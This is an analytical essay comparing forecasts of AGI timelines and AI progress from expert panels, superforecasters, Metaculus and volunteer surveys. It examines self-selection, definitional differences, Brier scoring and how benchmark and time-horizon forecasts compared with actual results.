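The summit's organisers published answers from 59 attendees. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the point by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The latest year anyone gave was 2045, which is earlier than the LEAP experts' median. The attendees' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

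The organisers warned that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it deserves their attention. When the organisers posted the results online, one commenter argued that self-selection probably affected the AGI dates too, though to a lesser extent. Someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to make a career of AI safety. People who worry mainly about AI's present harms, who often call themselves AI ethicists, would be unlikely to attend such a meeting.

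Attendees in the poll who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Judging by the spread of the dates, an attendee whose risk estimate was 24 percentage points (one standard deviation) above average would typically give a date only about a year earlier than average. The correlation may be stronger among AI researchers in general, because a group with few sceptics has a narrower range of opinions, which usually weakens any correlation between them.

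Other commenters disputed who had been at the meeting. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing the outlook of a few institutions close to effective altruism, and had given them essays by prominent members of that circle. He also objected that the organisers had then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the circle accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the essays.

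Another commenter listed five groups with different outlooks, including MIRI's circle, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. Inviting more people from all five might not have moved the results in one direction, because MIRI's circle would probably have raised the estimate of risk, while the academics would probably have lowered it and given later dates for AGI.

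### What the panel's 2050 means

To count as AGI under LEAP's definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

Panellists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100.

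Including that chance makes the date later. Assuming that agreement comes by 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises steadily. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

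Other parts of the question could make its date later than when experts expect AGI to exist. A company might build such a system and keep it for its own use, or panellists might argue for years about whether a system qualified. Neither would delay AGI under the summit's definition, which depended only on what machines could do, not on whether anyone sold them or agreed that they qualified.

### A misreported forecast

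The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to an earlier question about what panellists would say. The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of that year that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

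The forum writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the share of votes an expert expects for a scenario is different from the probability she gives it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. On average, she should expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. A reader who took that share for a probability would think her much more confident of rapid progress than she is.

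At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel's opinion, because researchers can check that in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". titotal accepted that the mistake affected only one of 18 questions and did not overturn the rest of the report. The AGI question from 2026 avoids this confusion because it asks for a probability, but each answer still combines an opinion about AI with an opinion about the panel.

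Another critic objected that even the survey's slowest scenario, "slow" progress, assumed a lot, including robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. A co-author of the report replied that "slow" was meant to cover anything below the level it described as well, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level.

### Rising expectations and the risk of catastrophe

Metaculus's date may move because new forecasters have joined. A panel that keeps the same members can rule that out, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such panels may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050, but in spring 2026 it repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit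 cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more. The superforecasters moved closer to the experts, which they had not done on extinction risk during the tournament's months of argument.

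The ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
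| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The summit's 25% is not comparable with these figures, because it includes futures in which people survive but lose control. The Persuasion Tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance by 2100 to nearly the same event that LEAP's experts forecast. The LEAP experts' overall estimate is presumably lower, between their 2% for slow progress and their 10% for rapid progress. This fits the idea that self-selection raises estimates of risk, because the tournament's experts included many people with ties to effective altruism. But the tournament's figure came from 32 AI specialists in 2022, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may differ from AI specialists for other reasons.

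LEAP's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits, such as longer lives and faster economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports no new date for AGI. The panel therefore gave its median date of 2050 before the Riemann proof, and might give an earlier one now.

### How much definitions explain

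It is hard to say whether LEAP or the summit set the higher bar. The summit's definition included physical jobs, and several attendees said this made their dates later. One would have moved his dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. This makes the gap between the groups harder to explain, because LEAP left out physical work and still got a much later date. But LEAP demanded better performance at desk work and required a majority of the panel to agree. Definitions could explain the whole gap only if the summit's attendees expected about 17 years to pass between AI that can do most jobs and AI that meets LEAP's conditions.

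Changing the definition can shift the same people's forecasts by that much. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", a single system that passes four tests. But in a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. The AI experts gave 2046 for advanced AI and a 20% chance of AGI by 2070.

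The tournament's question about advanced AI is similar enough to the two on Metaculus to distinguish differences in definition from differences in opinion. It required a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar judges this harder than Metaculus's "weakly general" AI and easier than its "general" AI, which must also assemble the model car. On 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasts closed, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for "weakly general" AI and 2040 for "general" AI.

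The median date was 2046 among the tournament's AI experts and 2060 among its superforecasters. If they had agreed with Metaculus forecasters, their dates would have fallen between 2028 and 2040. Differences in definition cannot explain the superforecasters' later date, because they were forecasting an easier achievement than the one Metaculus forecasters expected 20 years earlier, in 2040. The harder Metaculus question does leave out the video game, but few people would think learning a game is more difficult than building the car.

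The evidence is weaker for the AI experts. Only nine of them answered, compared with between 32 and 34 superforecasters. The experts' median was just six years later than Metaculus's, and the range they considered 90% likely ran from 2029 to 2100. The teams' written reasons for expecting advanced AI late included the claim that Metaculus is too optimistic about AI, so at least some participants knew its forecasts and had rejected them.

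Superforecasters have not always given later dates than experts. Their dates were 14 years later in the tournament, but three years earlier on LEAP in 2026. This counts against assuming that the way researchers choose superforecasters will always produce a group that expects AGI late. It does not measure a change of mind, because the people and the questions were different.

Asking several groups the same question also removes the effect of definitions. Müller and Bostrom did this in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist, then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within the following 30 years. The median answer was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50% among the most cited AI researchers. When the period was two years, the medians were 15% and 5%. These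 differences must come from who was asked and who replied, though they could reflect either optimism or knowledge.

Recruited panels can also disagree with each other on the same question. In February 2026, Karger and colleagues gave LEAP's members a shorter version of a survey they had begun with their own sample the previous October. The median economist in their sample gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 10% chance, while the median economist on LEAP gave it 20%. Timing may explain some of the difference. But neither figure can serve as a neutral standard for measuring volunteers' bias, because inviting a different set of economists may change the answer.

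### The experts who answered a question about growth

The tournament's AI experts gave a median 25% chance of explosive growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, but only five of them answered the question. Participants did not answer every question, and those who take explosive growth seriously may have been more likely to choose this one. The organisers later repeated the question in their follow-up survey, which many more people answered.

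| Group | Median during the tournament | Median in the follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |

The first column includes only people who also took part in the follow-up. Both surveys asked whether world output would in any year exceed 115% of its previous peak, so a change of definition cannot explain the fall from 25% to 5%. This is the tournament's most direct evidence that people who choose to answer a question may answer it differently from people who would have skipped it, but it concerns economic growth rather than the date of AGI.

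The AI experts' result is suggestive, but it could also easily be due to chance. Suppose that six of the 23 experts thought explosive growth at least 25% likely, and that the five who answered during the tournament were a random subset of the 23. The median of the five would be 25% or more if at least three of them came from the six, which would happen about 9% of the time. If eight of the 23 held that view, it would happen about 21% of the time. The superforecasters' figures come from larger groups and show almost no effect.

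The follow-up answers are also unreliable. The same survey asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year, and the 23 AI experts gave a median of 15%. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so their answer for 2100 should not have been lower. If 15% is closer to what they believed, the fall from 25% is much smaller.

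The conditions had also changed. Participants in the follow-up did not work in teams or receive rewards for good forecasts, so they may have thought less carefully. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was open, which probably raised their estimates. Because of all these differences, the comparison cannot be used to measure the effect of choosing a question, but it does show that 25% was a poor summary of what the tournament's AI experts believed about growth.

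### Disagreement within the groups

Group medians can hide how much the members of each group disagree. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, although individuals differed widely. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

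To find out what experts disagree about, Karger and colleagues asked them for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Participants then forecast American economic growth, both overall and if AI progress was rapid, giving a range as well as a best guess. Karger and colleagues used these answers to work out what each person expected if progress was not rapid. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, into four parts. These are the results for economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

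| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, for a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth, for a given speed of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about how fast AI will progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given speed of AI progress contributed more than 50 times as much to the variation in growth forecasts as disagreement about the speed itself. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They contrast this with a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, which argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics but disagree about whether such AI will arrive.

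Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because most think AI will have little effect on growth. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. If rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points, the growth forecasts of two economists who give it a 40% and a 10% chance will differ by about a quarter of a point.

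The result would change among people who expect AI to transform the economy. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 6% or 8% if AI progress is rapid and about 2% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other gives it 10%. In that example, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the variation, and disagreement about growth at a given speed of progress accounts for 3%. Cunningham's description could therefore be right about communities whose members already believe that capable AI would transform the economy, even if it is wrong about these economists.

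Part of the 16.1% may be unrelated to AI, because about two-thirds of it comes from forecasts for slow or moderate progress, where economists could be disagreeing about trade, immigration or an ageing population. Participants may also have imagined different things when they read about "rapid" progress. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because in their written explanations participants usually departed from the description in the same way, with faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

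The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues worked in industry or policy. Their median forecast for growth under rapid AI progress was 5.3% a year by 2050, compared with 3.5% among the economists. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may still have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations, some of whom may have been among the roughly 4,700 experts who were invited but did not finish the survey.

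## Whose forecasts about AI have proved more accurate?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but several of the groups that disagree about it have also made shorter-range forecasts, many of which can now be scored. If people who volunteer forecasts lean towards early dates, their short-range forecasts should tend to be too early. There was weak evidence of this on Metaculus in 2021. Since then, forecasters of nearly every kind have underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have overestimated them.

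### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability somebody gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two people forecast an event that then happens:

- Ann gave it 80%, so she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Ben gave it 30%, so he scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

Lower scores are better, and because errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely has an expected score of 0.16 if they say 80% and 0.20 if they say 100%. Always saying 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

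A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The best score anyone can expect on fair coin tosses is 0.25, but forecasting that the sun will rise earns a score close to 0. A fair comparison between two groups therefore requires both to answer the same questions at about the same time.

Questions about when something will happen are harder to score, because events that happen early can be scored first. Suppose forecasters in 2020 expected each of ten inventions around 2040, and were right on average. Any invention that had arrived by 2026 would be well ahead of the forecast, so anyone who scored only those inventions would conclude that the forecasters had been much too cautious.

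The forecaster Charles Dillon ran into this problem in July 2021, when he checked Metaculus's record on AI. Seven of its 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than expected. He therefore calculated how likely forecasters had thought each of the 41 developments was to have happened by then. They had given five of them at least a 75% chance, and only two of those five had happened.

Dillon also looked at 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a fixed date. The forecasters' probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would occur, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, luck alone would produce a count this low about once in 40 times. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, which makes the shortfall less surprising. Dillon considered the result weak evidence that Metaculus users expected things to happen too soon.

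### Metaculus up to 2023

In 2023 a critic said Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all its resolved AI questions, including 64 yes-or-no questions that 2,052 users had answered. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result further from 50%, scored 0.182.

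Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right scores badly on questions that could easily go either way. A score of 0.207 therefore doesn't necessarily show poor forecasting, although it is much closer to the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time than to a perfect score. Metaculus simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that its community's probabilities had been exactly right, and the simulated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is consistent with good forecasting on hard questions but does not prove it.

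Metaculus users did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. The score for these is roughly the Brier score averaged over every possible cut-off, such as "before 2024" and "before 2025". The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for somebody who spread the probability evenly over the range.

These results show that the forecasts were better than chance, but such forecasts can still be consistently biased in one direction. Metaculus was also assessing its own forecasts, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data. It sensibly warned that a good record across many AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one, such as the date of AGI.

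Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested whether forecasters tended to expect too much or too little progress. His employer, Open Philanthropy, had commissioned 111 questions in 2019 and put up prize money, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. For each of these, he noted where the true value fell within the range that forecasters had considered possible. The true values should spread evenly across those ranges if forecasters have no bias, and bunch at the low end if they expect too much progress.

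The forecasts showed no bias across the 69 questions as a whole, but they erred in opposite directions on different subjects. Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance.

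Prieto saw problems with concluding that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world lag behind. One of the computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mainly on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about the faster progress that followed.

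An older set of questions is a better test of people who worry about AI. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus put some AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto found no evidence of bias in the group's forecasts on the 34 questions that had resolved. The group also did better than the participants in the prize tournament, although its questions may have been easier.

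### The first results of the Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament gave superforecasters and domain experts the same questions, which allows a fair comparison. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. These included questions on three AI benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts), and on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

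| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts still did badly on the Olympiad. If that question is scored as yes-or-no, their 8.6% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, both very poor. The four questions are also fewer than four independent tests, because the same improvement in language models decided all of them.

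The pattern reversed on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress but superforecasters were closer. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes.

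In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, as AI Impacts' argument about optimists entering a field implies they would. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism that happened to suit the subject, as well as to their knowledge.

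Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Such rules suit many of the questions, which were about rare disasters that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

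The tie in overall accuracy is a poor guide to who understands AI, because it partly reflects questions about nuclear weapons and solar power. The experts did better on the AI questions, which are more relevant to AI timelines. But there were few of those questions, and the superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks do not show that their much lower estimates of extinction risk were also wrong.

### Volunteers who expected AGI soon

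The closest thing to a test of self-selected forecasters is a survey by the AI Digest. It recruited 421 people, mostly through its AI newsletter and the social network X, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Half of these volunteers expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast chance of such machines by then was much less than even. Three-quarters of the volunteers gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. If self-selection makes people expect too much of AI in the short run, this group's short-run forecasts should be too high.

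| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

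The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of this accuracy came from late information. OpenAI's model o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the reference figures some weeks after the survey opened. But the volunteers also correctly predicted large gains over the rest of the year.

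The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen people gave and found two likely causes. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

The volunteers did less well on events outside the benchmarks. In one set of questions, they forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI abolished a fourth rating, for persuasion, before that forecast could be scored.) The average Brier score for these three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting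 50% each time, though three questions are too few to draw conclusions from. Many volunteers had argued that models would not invent truly new weapons, but the weapons rating rose because models gave useful help to people with only basic training, which was also enough to raise it.

The survey respondents' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, while revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubled or tripled the starting figure, and even tripling the correct one would have given a forecast of only about $19 billion.

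The volunteers made the opposite mistake about public opinion, overestimating in the survey what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few had forecast more than 5%, expecting lost jobs or worries about safety to alarm the public. People who think about the dangers of AI every day may overestimate how often others do.

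The survey therefore provides no evidence that people who expect AGI soon overestimate what AI will do within a year. Their forecasts were too cautious about money and most of the benchmarks, but they overestimated how many others would come to share their concern.

### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has had less time to build a record, but one of its forecasts has been tested. In August and September 2025, its organisers asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize and include the Riemann hypothesis. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts gave a median chance of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

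The proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude came roughly 14 months later. If the question resolves as "yes", the experts' forecasts of 10% and 20% will have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.64, respectively.

One surprise does not prove that a forecaster was wrong, and the panel's reasons are more informative than its score. Many of the doubtful members pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. That rate implies a 4% chance each year, or about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The panel's medians almost match these figures. The typical expert seems to have expected AI to make hardly any difference to how often such problems were solved in the first five years.

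The more confident members argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer, and that existing language models would be enough if people combined them with tools such as Lean. Later events closely matched this argument. They were less successful at guessing which problem would be solved first. Many relied on a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one, later identified as a problem about fluid flow.

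Doubters thought a solution would need a deep conceptual breakthrough, and several said it would take entirely new kinds of AI. One cited a June 2025 remark by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The doubters were applying the sceptics' claim that present methods lack something essential. In this case the claim could be tested, and it proved wrong within a year and a half.

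Some of the low forecasts are easier to defend. The institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize, and several panellists took this to rule out 2027 whatever AI could do. A forecast of 5% made for that reason was about when the institute would award the prize. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less, so a large minority came much closer than the median.

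### How long a task AI can finish

The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, a measure that features in many arguments about AGI. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve relating that time, the task's length, to the agent's chance of success. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

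The Forecasting Research Institute reports on a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, in which panellists forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The best at the time was an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

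Panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Oddly, the experts expected the horizon to slightly more than double in eight months, and then take at least three years to do so again. Perhaps they thought progress would slow sharply, or perhaps they continued the trend for the near date and relied on general caution for the distant one.

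METR published its next update on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. He does not give the success rate, so the figure may not be comparable with the panel's. But METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80% horizon had also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it would have reached between ten and eleven hours by late November. That would be three times the panel's forecast for the end of the year, and more than the median expert expected for 2030.

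People who follow AI more closely made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 entrants in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave it only a one-in-five chance of passing 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, conceded that her forecast looked much too conservative. If Faisal's figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is a 50% horizon, then the horizon had reached the top of her range with more than a month of the year left.

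Another forecast concerned the time horizon of models working without written-out reasoning, a measure of how hard a problem they can solve. Based on results up to April 2026, one team expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, the same team tested GPT-6 Astra and roughly estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*).

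These comparisons depend on how well time horizons can be measured. METR warned in May that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the uncertainty range for March's 12-hour result was about 5 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks which take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolated from the easier stretch should have forecast too much progress on the harder one, which makes it more striking that the forecasts for 2026 were too low.

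The forecasts that proved too low nearly all concerned work that a computer can check. In November METR added longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

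### Alarming forecasts that came late

Concerned forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had taken seriously the possibility that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps he had thought plausible.

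Within months, AI progress fell behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Readers compared the scenario with GPT-5's results in a discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. One noted that the scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified reaching 85% by the end of August, when the true figure was about 75%. The best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. Another reader noted that the scenario's steepest curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Even the horizon METR announced in May 2026, 3 hours and 6 minutes, was below four hours.

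The same forecasters then made the opposite error and underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their own model, and even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

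Nobody can score that forecast with much confidence, because the outcome is an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and it had to redact much of its evidence. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of that range, the model did not do so badly. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts substantially, mainly because of METR's report. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. By November every member of the group thought this would probably happen in 2027.

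Critics can still argue that *AI 2027* exaggerates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data OpenAI and Google had published about research tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario were more than 110 times as long as those AI managed in practice. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

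Naam compares METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions, with a company's own tasks, which depend on knowledge of its code and plans. A forecast of METR's measure can be accurate even if AI struggles with ordinary office work. But forecasters use the measure to argue that AI will soon do such work, and Naam's figures are good evidence against assuming that success on one kind of task carries over to the other. The figures also explain how, in the same month, informed people could call the scenario five months too slow and a hundred times too optimistic.

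### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Forecasters with good short-range records disagree about AGI, which limits how useful those records are. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AGI later did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be luck, so a year of results gave no reason to prefer either group's date. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-term risks.

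Longer-range questions will soon provide more evidence, but some will provide little. One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given nine times as much probability to what happened. Both groups consider it much more likely that he won't, but that outcome would barely distinguish them, because the superforecasters gave it 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only 1.09.

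The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is easier to test. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Such AI would be close to AGI as most people understand it. The expert panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the panel's chance for 2028 must be lower. If no such AI has arrived by the deadline, somebody who gave it a 5% chance will have assigned about twice as much probability to the actual outcome as somebody who gave it 50%. That would be real evidence against the early date, though far from a refutation. If it has arrived, the person who gave it 50% will have assigned ten times as much probability to the outcome as the other.

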